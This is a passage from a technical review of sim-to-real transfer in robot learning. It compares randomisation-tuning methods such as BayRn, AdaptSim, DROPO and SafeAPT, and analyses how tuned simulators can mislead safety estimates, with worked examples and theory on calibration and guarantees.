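Muratore and colleagues then compared the methods using 20 policies each, with five real rollouts per policy and 700 in total. On the pendulum, the median policies from BayRn, SimOpt and fixed randomisation all passed the success threshold, but results varied much more with fixed randomisation. Policies trained without randomisation failed on both machines, although they solved the simulated tasks very well. BayRn beat fixed randomisation at ball-in-a-cup. The paper does not state explicitly whether the 20 BayRn policies are separate from the 20 that a full search produces, so it is unclear how many of these rollouts were fresh trials.

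SimOpt failed on the pendulum because its matching step sometimes settled on extreme parameters. These produced a useless policy, whose poor recordings then made the next match worse. BayRn uses only the real return, so it cannot distinguish a policy that trained badly from one that trained well but failed to transfer.

Muratore and colleagues deliberately left out parameter matching because, they argue, randomised training makes a well-fitted model less valuable. They also expect the search to find realistic parameters indirectly, because realistic simulators should train good policies. In a simulated check with two unknown masses, the search came within 1 per cent of one and 4 per cent of the other. On the real pendulum, the final means of all four parameters were within 5 per cent of their nominal values. But the search could move those means only 20 per cent in either direction, so it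 could not have settled on badly wrong physics.

### AdaptSim: learning the tuning rule in simulation

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, do most of the searching in simulation to save real rollouts. They first train a rule for changing the distribution. The program picks a simulated world $E$ to play the part of reality, hides its parameters, and starts from a random distribution with mean $\phi_0$. It trains a policy on that distribution, runs it in $E$, and gives the recorded rollout $\tau_i$ to the rule $f$, which moves each parameter up or down by a fixed step or leaves it alone. Reinforcement learning adjusts the rule to maximise

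$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{I}\gamma^{i}R\big(\pi_{\phi_i};E\big)\Big],\qquad \phi_{i+1}=\phi_i+f(\phi_i,\tau_i),$$

where $R$ is the task reward that the policy $\pi_{\phi_i}$ earns in $E$, and $I$ is the number of adjustments. After practising on many such worlds, the rule goes to the real robot, where it usually adapts two starting distributions side by side with two real rollouts each per round. The method returns the policy with the highest real reward, so that winning reward is likely to be somewhat inflated.

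Ren and colleagues chose tasks that their simulator could not represent properly. In one, a Franka Panda arm had to push a bottle across a table with a rubber patch, hard enough that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach. The two bottles used were the same size but had different masses. The real bottles consistently slid different distances, although mass does not affect sliding distance in the simulator. In the other task, the arm had to scoop up pieces of food with a spatula that bends in reality but not in the simulator.

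With the heavy bottle, AdaptSim reached a reward of about 0.83 after 16 real trials, meaning it missed the target by about 3.4 centimetres. Training directly on real data took about 40 trials to do as well. A version of BayRn's search reached 0.65 after 24 trials and 0.80 after 48. AdaptSim saves robot time but needs more computing time. Learning the rule for the scooping task took 36 hours, while a full run of BayesSim, the Bayesian method of the previous section, took about six. AdaptSim could then use the same rule for every kind of food.

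AdaptSim also did better than BayesSim on most of the real objects. BayesSim underestimated the friction of the table and the rubber patch, so its policy pushed the bottle too gently. With a thin slice of toy cucumber, AdaptSim's policy succeeded 60 per cent of the time and BayesSim's failed every time. But these averages come from ten trials per bottle and five per food, and AdaptSim could not produce a working policy for Brussels sprouts.

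### Training well and predicting well

The cucumber slice was a thin cylinder. Of the two shapes available, BayesSim chose the cylinder and AdaptSim chose the ellipsoid. Training on the wrong shape produced a policy that lifted the spatula late, which worked on the real slice.

Ren and colleagues measured this effect more systematically on a simulated double pendulum. They put some of the target's parameters outside the range the methods could use, then compared the reward with how much the tuned simulator's trajectories differed from the target's.

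| What lay outside the range | Mismatch, AdaptSim | Mismatch, BayesSim | Reward, AdaptSim | Reward, BayesSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mass too small | 17.6 | 12.1 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| First mass too small | 21.7 | 11.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Damping too high | 39.9 | 16.4 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Both masses | 75.8 | 56.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

AdaptSim's simulator was the less accurate one in every row, and its policy earned the higher reward.

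The same thing can happen when the true value is within range. *BayRnTune* (Huang, Sontakke and colleagues, 2023) sped up BayRn by continuing to train earlier policies instead of starting afresh, and tested this on simulated robots. For a light walking robot held up by balloons, the search settled on a ground friction of 1.7, where performance had a second peak away from the true value. The policy still earned a reward of 56.09, against 14.11 for fixed randomisation. Huang and colleagues suspect that a jumping gait is easier to learn on a high-friction floor and then also works on many others.

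A condition set out by Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, explains why this is possible. Let $Q^{*}(s,a)$ be the highest expected return obtainable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Assuming there is a single best policy, a simulator trains it exactly when

$$\arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\text{sim}}(s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^{*}_{\text{real}}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

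The simulator therefore has to rank the right action first, but the returns it assigns can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a real arm drops a glass in 1 per cent of slow movements and 4 per cent of fast ones, and the only goal is to avoid drops. A simulator that overstates both rates tenfold, at 10 and 40 per cent, still trains the arm to move slowly, and so does one that understates them a hundredfold, at 0.01 and 0.04 per cent.

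A failure rate from a simulator tuned for success on the real task does not count as safety evidence until someone checks it against real failures. Engineers also cannot assume that the simulator overestimates the failure rate.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), who introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, treat prediction as a separate goal in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They ran nine navigation policies in a real laboratory and in a scanned replica of it in simulation. With simulator settings from a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Some policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along simulated walls, whereas the real robot stops when it hits a wall. Changing the settings to improve prediction raised the correlation to 0.844, although the simulator still put five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

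Even a perfect correlation would not establish a failure rate. If every policy failed ten times as often on the robot as in simulation, the correlation would be exactly 1. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a learned video simulator that underestimated how often one policy succeeded, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the policy's real performance across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions. In the tests of *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), by contrast, all the models did worse on the real robot than in simulation, especially on tasks with precise alignment or complex contact.

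### When the physics does not need to be right

Advocates of tuning for success reply that nobody can build an exact replica, so it makes little sense to demand one. Ren and colleagues call the remaining gap "irreducible" in tasks such as scooping, and argue that matching methods focus on parts of the motion that don't affect the task. Anand and colleagues add that a simulator fitted for accuracy doesn't show which errors would change a decision.

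Trials on a real robot also suggest that simulating more physics can make training worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation policies for Spot, a four-legged robot, in a detailed simulation and a crude one. The detailed simulation computed joint torques and contact forces 240 times a second. The crude one just moved the robot to wherever its commanded velocity would take it. Over five routes in an office lobby, the policy from the crude simulation always reached the goal, while policies from the detailed one succeeded 20 to 60 per cent of the time. This was partly because the crude simulation ran faster and provided ten times as much experience in less training time.

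The reply is right for claims that rest on fresh real trials, which the ellipsoid in AdaptSim's simulator does not undermine. In Truong's results, the real Spot followed much the same paths as the simulated one, so a crude simulator can predict some things well. But the simulated Spot has no legs that could slip, so the absence of falls in simulation is not evidence of how often the real Spot falls.

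The reply is also wrong for claims that extend beyond the tested conditions. An engineer might want to know whether the bottle policy would still be safe with a fuller, heavier bottle. Raising the mass in the AdaptSim simulator would suggest that nothing changes, but trials with the two real bottles have already shown otherwise.

Anand and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Often many simulators train equally good policies, so an engineer can choose the most accurate one without losing performance. That would favour realistic parameters over ones that happen to work, such as the friction of 1.7. Their tests were all simulated, and in one the tuned mass of a small quadcopter differed from the true mass although the policy flew almost optimally. Checking accuracy on ordinary flights would also not show whether the simulator models a crash correctly.

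### Harms missing from the real score

The real return can steer the search away from harm only if harm lowers that return. In BayRn's ball-in-a-cup task, the simulated reward penalized moving the hand away from its starting position, but the operator's score did not, so a violent swing that caught the ball counted as a full success. The pendulum's reward fell slightly with speed and motor voltage, which is the closest any of these hardware tasks came to a safety penalty. AdaptSim scored the bottle task by the bottle's distance from the target and the scooping task by the share of food on the spatula, with no term for contact force.

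When the score leaves out a harm, a safe policy and a dangerous one score the same if they do the task equally well. If speed or force helps with the task, the more dangerous policy will score higher and the search will favor it. Force helps in the bottle task, since the bottle has to slide beyond the arm's reach and the top pushing speed was already near the arm's limit.

Adding a penalty for harm to the score would help much more with frequent harms than with rare ones. Suppose a policy injures someone in 1 rollout in 200. BayRn allows five real rollouts for each policy, and these would include an injury only about 2.5 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the Gaussian process would receive the same score as for a harmless policy, however large the penalty. Even if all 100 rollouts of a full search carried that risk, the chance of seeing no injury would be about 61 per cent.

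Near misses are more common than injuries, so a few rollouts can provide more data on them. In the Spot trials, Truong and colleagues set the manufacturer's collision avoidance to act at 10 centimetres and counted how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. A tuning method could subtract a count like this from the real return, but someone would still have to establish how often a near miss turns into a collision.

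## Theory and simulated tests of where a tuned simulator misleads

Trials on a real robot show whether a tuned policy worked, but they rarely show what the tuned simulator got wrong, because nobody knows the true friction of every surface or the length of every delay. Researchers can avoid this problem through mathematical analysis, where they assume a particular error and work out what follows from it. They can also run simulated tests, where a second simulator replaces the real robot, so they know the true values.

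### Fitting a simulator that leaves something out

Statisticians were studying this problem before robotics researchers began tuning randomisation distributions. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dealt with programs whose users must infer some of the parameters from observations of the real system. As *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) sets it out, their model is

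$$y(x)=\eta(x,\xi)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the conditions of the experiment, $y$ is the measurement, $\eta(x,\xi)$ is the program's prediction with parameters $\xi$, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The remaining term, $\delta(x)$, is the discrepancy, the structural error that remains under conditions $x$ even with the right parameters. According to *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015), Kennedy and O'Hagan held that the discrepancy is not zero, because such models rest on simplifications that do not match reality exactly.

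SimOpt, BayesSim and DROPO have no discrepancy term, so their fitted parameters absorb the structural error. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) warns that this often biases the parameter estimates. *Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) shows with a simple example that the estimates, and the predictions based on them, can also be over-confident. More data of the same sort will not help, because each new measurement narrows the fitted distribution even if its centre is in the wrong place.

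### A cart with a hidden delay

The effect is easy to calculate for a cart that brakes in front of a wall. Suppose that the true friction between its locked wheels and the floor is 0.5, and that the brakes engage 0.1 seconds after the command. From a speed $v$, the cart stops after a distance

$$d(v)=v\,t_{\text{delay}}+\frac{v^{2}}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction and $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. An engineer has a simulator in which friction is adjustable, but which has no delay.

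The engineer records how far the cart travels when it brakes from 4 metres per second. It travels 2.03 metres, 0.40 during the delay and 1.63 while braking. A simulator with no delay can produce 2.03 metres only if the friction is 0.40, so the fit gives that value, and the simulator then matches every recorded run. If small variations between runs leave a standard deviation of 0.01 in the fitted friction, a hundred times as many runs from the same speed would reduce that to 0.001, but the mean would stay at 0.40.

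At lower speeds, the tuned simulator underestimates the stopping distance. The distance covered during the delay is proportional to speed, while the braking distance is proportional to its square, so lower friction can make up for the delay at only one speed. From 1 metre per second, the tuned simulator predicts a stop in 12.7 centimetres, but the real cart takes 20.2.

| | Stop from 4 m/s | Stop from 1 m/s | Collisions from 1 m/s with 15 cm of clearance |
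|---|---|---|---|
| Real cart | 2.03 m | 20.2 cm | Every time |
| Simulator before tuning, friction uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.02 to 4.08 m | 6.4 to 25.5 cm | 23% |
| Tuned simulator, friction 0.40 with standard deviation 0.01 | 2.03 m | 12.7 cm | Almost none |

If the wall is 15 centimetres away when the cart is told to brake, the real cart hits it every time. The simulated cart hits it only when friction is below about 0.34. That threshold is six standard deviations below the tuned mean, so the tuned simulator predicts fewer than one collision in a billion runs. Before tuning, 23 per cent of simulated runs ended in a collision, which would at least have made the engineer look more closely.

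The wide friction range predicted collisions by luck. Its simulations also left out the delay, but the range happened to include floors slippery enough to cause long stops on their own. A range from 0.35 to 0.8 would also have included the true friction but would have predicted no collisions.

Other structural errors make a tuned simulator too pessimistic. Suppose the simulator includes a 0.1-second delay that the real cart does not have. The real cart stops from 4 metres per second in 1.63 metres, so the fit raises the friction to 0.66 to compensate for the delay. From 1 metre per second, this simulator predicts a stopping distance of 17.7 centimetres and a collision every time, but the real cart stops in 10.2 centimetres and never touches the wall. The direction of the error can change with speed. In the original example, the tuned simulator underestimates the stopping distance at 1 metre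 per second, but at 6 metres per second it predicts 4.57 metres when the real cart needs only 4.27.

The usual checks might not reveal the problem. Kamaras and colleagues look for probability piling up at the edge of the allowed range, but 0.40 is well inside a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Testing at a similar speed would not help much, since at 3.5 metres per second the tuned simulator is wrong by only about 4 centimetres in 160. Recording the cart's position over time would be more useful than measuring the stopping distance alone, because it would show the cart rolling on at full speed for a tenth of a second.

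Wrong parameters did little harm in DROPO's test with the hopping robot, but that test measured how well the trained policy hopped. The cart example is about using the simulator to predict failures under conditions that the tuning data did not include.

### Putting the error back into the model

One remedy is to estimate the discrepancy along with the parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, the same type of statistical model that BayRn uses for real returns. For the cart, however, the recordings from 4 metres per second cannot distinguish between a friction of 0.5 with a discrepancy of 40 centimetres, a friction of 0.45 with 22 centimetres, and a friction of 0.40 with none.

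Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan call this confounding, and find that only meaningful prior information about the discrepancy resolves it. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of slides on the same work, describes their example, a "simple machine" with the linear model $z_i=\beta x_i+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$. Adding a Gaussian process for $\delta$ made their predictions correct within the range of the data, but they recovered the true parameter values only with realistic prior assumptions about $\delta$.

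Later work is similarly cautious about the parameters. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), they are guaranteed to converge to their physical values only if there is no discrepancy, or if it averages zero over the conditions and does not depend on the parameters. The cart's delay always makes the stop longer, so its effect cannot average zero and the guarantee does not apply. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, Tuo and Wu (2017) note that the method can give unreasonable parameter values, but prove that its predictions converge to the true physical response in the setting they analyse.

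*A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* describes another standard approach, which is to redefine the "true" parameter as the one that brings the model closest to the observed data. By that definition, the cart's true friction is 0.40. This definition is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict stops from 4 metres per second, but the value would change with the speeds in the data set.

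Varying the conditions is more helpful, and *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* lists it among the ways to separate parameters from discrepancy. A single stop from 1 metre per second would imply a friction of 0.25, which contradicts the 0.40 from the faster runs and shows that the simulator is missing something. An engineer who suspected a delay could calculate both the delay and the friction exactly from the two distances. But someone has to think of the delay first. Tiboni and colleagues point out that users of randomisation must decide which parameters to vary, and say that they chose theirs by hand, using their knowledge of the task.

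### States that the current policy avoids

In online methods such as SimOpt, the current policy determines which conditions appear in the data. Suppose the cart's first policy always brakes from 4 metres per second, well before the wall. More rollouts of this policy will keep matching the tuned simulator's predictions. The engineer then trains a second policy that learns to creep up to the wall at 1 metre per second and brake with 15 centimetres to spare. The second policy scores well in simulation, but the simulator's accuracy at that speed is untested. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2012 for models learned from data.

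SimOpt would record the second policy too, and the next fit would account for the slow stops, but the data on them would come from a collision. The method can correct an error only after a policy has encountered it, which may be too late if the error affects safety.

Coverage can be a problem even without structural error. Suppose that the engineer adds the delay to the simulator as a second adjustable parameter but still has only stopping distances from 4 metres per second. Three of the many settings that fit perfectly are:

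- friction 0.40 with no delay, which predicts 12.7 centimetres from 1 metre per second
- friction 0.50 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, which predicts 20.2 centimetres
- friction 0.66 with a delay of 0.2 seconds, which predicts 27.7 centimetres

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* proves a general version of this for distributions fitted to stored data. If the recordings cover too few states and actions, adding more recordings brings the fit close to a set of distributions that fit equally well, but not necessarily to the correct one. A slight change in what the recordings cover cannot add distributions far from that set. But without further assumptions, the paper cannot bound the size of the set.

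This matters most for failures, because a good policy avoids them. If an arm always stays 10 centimetres away from a glass, its rollouts contain no information about how hard it would hit the glass. As the policy gets better, the new data include fewer of the contacts, slips and falls that a safety claim is about. ASID trains exploration policies to produce informative motions, but the most informative way to learn about a collision may be to cause one.

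The same thing can happen to the simulated worlds. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) adapt a randomisation distribution without any real data, favouring worlds where the policy earns high rewards. They note that the distribution could concentrate on a few easy worlds, so they penalise it for moving too far from a wide starting distribution. In some of their experiments, the distribution also collapsed when they drew test worlds from the learned distribution instead of the wide one, because they then never tested the policy in the worlds the method had made improbable.

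On a simulated robot, one method narrowed the range of body densities from 10–5,000 to 285–2,420. This makes sense for training if the task is impossible outside the new range. But a failure rate measured over the narrower range would leave out worlds that the method dropped because the policy did badly in them.

### Policies that got lucky in training

A simulator with no errors can still make a policy look better than it is, if the policy learned from a limited sample of simulated worlds. Suppose that training draws $n$ worlds, $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$, and picks the policy with the highest average return over them:

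$$\hat{J}_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i),\qquad \hat{\theta}_n=\arg\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta).$$

For a policy chosen in advance, $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it is right on average. The winner's score tends to be too high because, like the best of OpenAI's seven robot-hand policies, it may have won partly by luck. Averaged over all possible samples,

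$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\big]\;\ge\;\max_\theta J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat{\theta}_n)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the winner's score in its training worlds, and the right-hand side is its average score over the whole distribution. The simulation optimisation bias, which Muratore and co-authors described in 2018, is the amount by which the winner's training score exceeds the best achievable score, $\max_\theta J(\theta)$.

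The bias can be large for failures. Suppose twenty policies each fail in 10 per cent of simulated worlds, independently of one another. If each policy runs in twenty worlds, there is about a 93 per cent chance that at least one completes all its runs without a failure. Anyone who picks that policy and quotes its record will report no failures, even though its true failure rate is 10 per cent.

Testing the chosen policy in newly drawn worlds removes this error. New worlds also help during training. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) compared drawing new systems at every training step with using one fixed set. They worked with linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus noise. With the same amount of computation, drawing new systems gave better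 controllers and less variation between training runs.

However, testing a policy in new worlds from the same distribution cannot reveal a structural error. Even with a million new friction values from the cart's tuned distribution, the simulator would still predict no collisions. Tuning can also make this check look more reassuring than it should. If the tuned distribution is very narrow, the worlds drawn from it are almost identical, so a policy will score about the same in new worlds as in training, and simulation optimisation bias will be small. Similar scores show only that the policy did not depend on a lucky sample.

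### Tests with a second simulator as reality

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, was an early attempt to adapt a distribution of simulated worlds to a target system. Mozifian and colleagues describe its two parts. The first trains the policy on the worlds where it does worst, using a measure called conditional value at risk. With $q_\epsilon(\theta)$ as the return that the policy falls below in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the worlds, the objective is

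$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\;\big|\;J(\theta,\xi)\le q_\epsilon(\theta)\big].$$

The second part uses Bayesian inference to shift the distribution towards worlds that make the target's recorded trajectories more likely. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* credits EPOpt with showing that data from the target could reveal physical parameters, but notes that EPOpt was tested only in simulation.

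Training on the worst worlds helps with the problem of averages. In the earlier example, the fast policy hit the table in one simulated world out of twenty. Over the worst tenth of worlds, it averages 50 and the slow policy averages 90, so EPOpt's objective would favour the slow one. This works only while the dangerous world stays in the distribution, and the second part of EPOpt may remove it. In the cart example, the average stopping distance from 1 metre per second over the worst tenth of worlds is 22.3 centimetres before tuning and 13.3 after it. With 15 centimetres of clearance, the cart would look safe after tuning, even when judged by its worst worlds.

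The benchmark compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROID and DROPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper with 4 simulation parameters, a two-legged "half-cheetah" with 8, a two-legged walker with 13 and a humanoid with 30. It tested each robot under three conditions. In the easiest, the two simulators differed only in parameters that the methods could adjust. The second added noise to the target's measurements. In the third, between one and seven parameters, depending on the robot, were fixed at 20 per cent below their true values, which acted as a structural error.

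Each online method could run up to five policies on the target, with one rollout of at most 200 steps for each, or about ten seconds of movement in total. DROID and DROPO received the recordings that SimOpt had collected, so all three had the same information. BayRn had some extra information, because its search began with the results of ten policies trained on random uniform ranges.

The quality of the current policy limited the online methods. SimOpt solved all four tasks in the easiest condition, but a variant that collected all its data with the poor first policy failed on the walker. With noisy measurements, SimOpt did worse, especially on the harder tasks, because its intermediate policies sometimes failed and set back the later rounds. It also struggled on the humanoid in the third condition, and the benchmark's authors suspect the same cause. BayRn had trouble with eight or more parameters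 when it could try only five policies, and the benchmark's authors left it out of the humanoid tests. But on the hopper with a wrong mass, BayRn did better than the other methods, probably because it optimises the real return without estimating parameters.

DROID had a different problem because it uses open-loop replay, sending the recorded motor commands to the simulated robot regardless of what that robot is doing. A small early difference can grow until the simulated walker falls over, and after that the distance between the simulated and recorded trajectories carries little information about the parameters. On the walker, giving DROID more recordings sometimes made the resulting policy worse. DROPO also replays recorded commands, but it keeps resetting the simulator to the recorded state, so the errors do not build up. SimOpt avoids the problem because its policy can react to what happens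 in simulation.

DROPO had the highest average return overall. It solved all the tasks with clean or noisy data from a single rollout, and was also the best method overall in the third condition. However, it needs to know the full state of the real system, takes longer to run, and depends heavily on the noise setting $\epsilon$.

The benchmark is good evidence about how the methods fail, but limited evidence about safety. Its results are averages over only three random seeds and measure the policy's return in the target. The benchmark does not report how the number of falls each tuned simulator predicted compares with the number that occurred in the target, although the researchers could have checked this because they had the target simulator. The structural errors were also fairly mild. Masses that are 20 per cent too low leave the basic equations intact, whereas the cart's simulator lacked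 a delay altogether.

### What the guarantees assume

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) proves that, under mild conditions, randomised training can transfer to the real system without any real training data. The paper treats the simulator as a set of possible worlds and stresses the importance of memory, because a policy can use what has happened so far to identify which world it is in.

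For distributions fitted to real recordings, *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* proves that, as the number of recorded steps grows, the distribution shrinks to a point at the true parameters. The main assumptions are:

- Some setting of the simulator reproduces the real dynamics exactly.
- The recordings include the full state of the system.
- The parameters lie within known limits, and the simulator's predictions change smoothly with them.
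- Every recorded step has at least a minimum probability under every distribution that the method considers.
- The recorded steps are independent and come from a fixed way of operating the robot.
- The recordings cover enough situations for only the true parameters to explain them.

The paper relaxes some of these assumptions. For example, the steps need not be independent if their statistical pattern stays the same over time, and a weaker condition can replace the minimum-probability requirement, which ordinary Gaussian noise would violate. But the theorem describes a limit, so an engineer cannot use it to work out how many recordings are enough.

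If no setting of the simulator is exactly right, the fit instead approaches whichever distribution best explains the recorded data on average. For this case, the paper bounds how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return on the real system:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\text{Gap}_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+2H^{2}\Delta .$$

The constant is 4 in the theorem's statement but 2 in its proof. $\text{Gap}_{\text{sim}}$ is the policy's shortfall in the tuned simulator, and $H$ is the number of steps in a rollout. $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones. It is 0 if the probabilities always agree and 1 if they do not overlap at all for some state and action.

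The bound is useful only when $\Delta$ is very small. Rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can fall short by more than $H$. In a rollout of 200 steps, the bound is lower than this limit only if $\Delta$ is below 0.0025. In the cart example, the real cart keeps moving at full speed for the first tenth of a second while the simulated one is already slowing down. Their next states hardly overlap, so $\Delta$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

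A similar argument bounds the error in the failure probability. If the real and simulated next states differ with probability at most $\Delta$ at each step, then whole rollouts of $H$ steps differ with probability at most $H\Delta$, and so the two failure probabilities differ by at most $H\Delta$. For this bound to guarantee an error below 1 percentage point over 200 steps, $\Delta$ would have to be below 0.00005 in every state, including those the robot has never visited.

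Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a more precise guarantee for a simpler problem. They consider a linear system with unknown coefficients and a controller that tries to keep the state near zero without using too much effort. The engineer runs $N$ experiments with random inputs, estimates the coefficients, and draws a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. The controller then trains on worlds drawn uniformly from that region. Once $N$ is large enough, the leading term in the bound on its excess cost, compared with the best possible controller, is proportional to

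$$\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{tr}\big(S\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information of the experiments, which ASID also uses, and $S$ measures how much an estimation error raises the cost. In the long run, no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. But treating the estimate as the truth does equally well in the long run, so any advantage of randomisation must come when data are scarce.

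In one example from the paper, treating an estimate as the truth leads to a controller that fails to stabilise the real system. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step, but the engineer's estimate is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate reduces the factor by 0.0424. This brings it to about 0.97 in the fitted model, so the state shrinks towards zero, but only to about 1.008 in the real system, so the state keeps growing. The simulator has no structural error, and its one parameter is wrong by only 4 per cent. A controller designed for the worst case over a suitable range that includes the true value would have kept the system stable.

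Fujinami and colleagues found that randomisation also helps when data are scarce. In 500 simulated repetitions with a system of three state variables, randomisation and worst-case design both needed fewer experiments to achieve stability than the simple method of treating the estimate as the truth. They could prove this advantage only for worst-case design. For randomisation, their proof requires more experiments than for the simple method.

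Their guarantee also depends on the true system being one of the candidates. They leave the case where no candidate is correct to future work, even though they regard tolerance of wrong models as a key reason randomisation works in practice. The proof requires a very narrow sampling region, at most 1/256 across in the units of the coefficients and often far narrower. Such conditions can be much stricter than necessary. For the example with the factor of 1.05, a general formula guarantees that one controller will work for values only within $2\times10^{-13}$ of the truth, but a direct calculation shows that a single controller can stabilise every value from 0.3 to 1.8.

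Nguyen-Le and Matni prove that their training procedure, which draws new systems at every step, gets as close as desired to the best controller for a given distribution. The proof requires a starting controller that already stabilises every system in the distribution, and a distribution at most 1/50,000 across. The theorem would apply just as well to a distribution centred on the wrong values.

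## Trials that put a safety limit inside the tuning loop

Every method that tunes a simulator with real rollouts has to run policies on the robot before the tuning is finished. Those policies come from a simulator that the engineer already believes is wrong. AdaptSim, one such method, does not check whether a policy is safe before running it on the real arm.

Collecting the data with a gentler policy would undermine the method. Ren and colleagues deliberately record the task policy, because slowly pushing food around a table does not show how the food behaves when a spatula hits it at speed. They note that a policy that fails badly may reveal little about the real environment, so a dangerous rollout can also be uninformative.

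### Maximising return under a limit

The usual way to add safety to the problem is to give each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and to limit the total cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The budget $d$ is the highest acceptable expected cost, and no amount of reward can compensate for exceeding it. Subtracting a penalty from the reward instead would let a policy make up for a crash by doing the task faster.

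The budget limits the probability of failure only for some definitions of cost. If a rollout has a cost of 1 when the policy breaks a stated safety limit and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, then $C_{\text{real}}$ is the failure probability, and a budget of 0.01 means at most one failure per 100 rollouts on average. With other costs, a policy can stay within the budget despite rare disasters. For example, a policy meets a budget of 5 if it has a cost of 50 in one rollout out of ten and 0 in the rest.

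The formula also constrains only the policy that the search returns, so a method could satisfy it even after breaking the robot several times during the search.

### SafeAPT: choosing among prepared policies

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) requires every policy run on the robot to stay within the safety limit. The method prepares a large collection of policies in simulation, then uses real trials to correct the simulator's predictions about them, without changing the simulation parameters.

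In one task, a robot arm hits a hockey puck towards a target. The program divides the places where the puck could land into cells and looks for the safest policy for each cell. It runs every candidate policy in several simulated worlds with different friction, and records the average landing place and the lowest safety score, which is the puck's smallest distance from the table's edge. An algorithm called MAP-Elites repeatedly picks a stored policy and changes it slightly at random. It keeps the new policy if the cell for that policy is empty or holds a less safe one.

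On the real robot, two Gaussian processes predict the reward and the safety score of each stored policy. Both start from the simulated values and change as real results come in, so each prediction is the simulator's output plus a learned discrepancy, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's model. SafeAPT picks the next policy by expected improvement, as BayRn does, but first rules out any policy that might be unsafe:

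$$\text{consider } x \text{ only if}\quad \mu_c(x)-\kappa\,\sigma_c(x)\;\ge\;c_{\min}.$$

Here $x$ is the policy's outcome in simulation, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of its predicted safety score, $c_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. In a simulated test, a lander had to learn to hover 100 metres above an asteroid with unknown gravity, without ever dropping below 40 metres. It hovered at around 200 metres in its first trial and moved lower in later trials as the predictions became more certain.

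If the Gaussian process is right, the chance of a violation in any one trial is at most $\Phi(-\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\kappa=2$ this limit is about 2.3 per cent, so the chance of at least one violation in 15 trials could be up to 34 per cent. With $\kappa=3$, the limit for 15 trials is about 2 per cent, but the robot has fewer policies to choose from.

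The guarantee therefore covers individual policies on the actual machine, but only if the Gaussian process describes that machine's safety scores correctly. Kaushik and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings by testing transfer from one simulation to another. They also assume that the real parameters lie within the simulated range.

The researchers compared SafeAPT with two reduced versions of itself and with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which searches directly over the policy's parameters. Each simulated run had 20 trials and each real run had up to 15.

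| Average violations per run | Simulated lander | Simulated arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| Without the learned safety model | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Policies prepared in one simulated world | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| Constrained Bayesian optimisation | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

In the real task, a Kuka arm hit an ice-hockey puck across a whiteboard. SafeAPT achieved the highest reward before any violation, 0.97 out of 1. It had no violations in eight runs, but at 95 per cent confidence that is compatible with a violation in up to about 31 per cent of runs. If all 120 possible trials are counted separately and treated as independent, the upper limit is about 2.5 per cent per trial.

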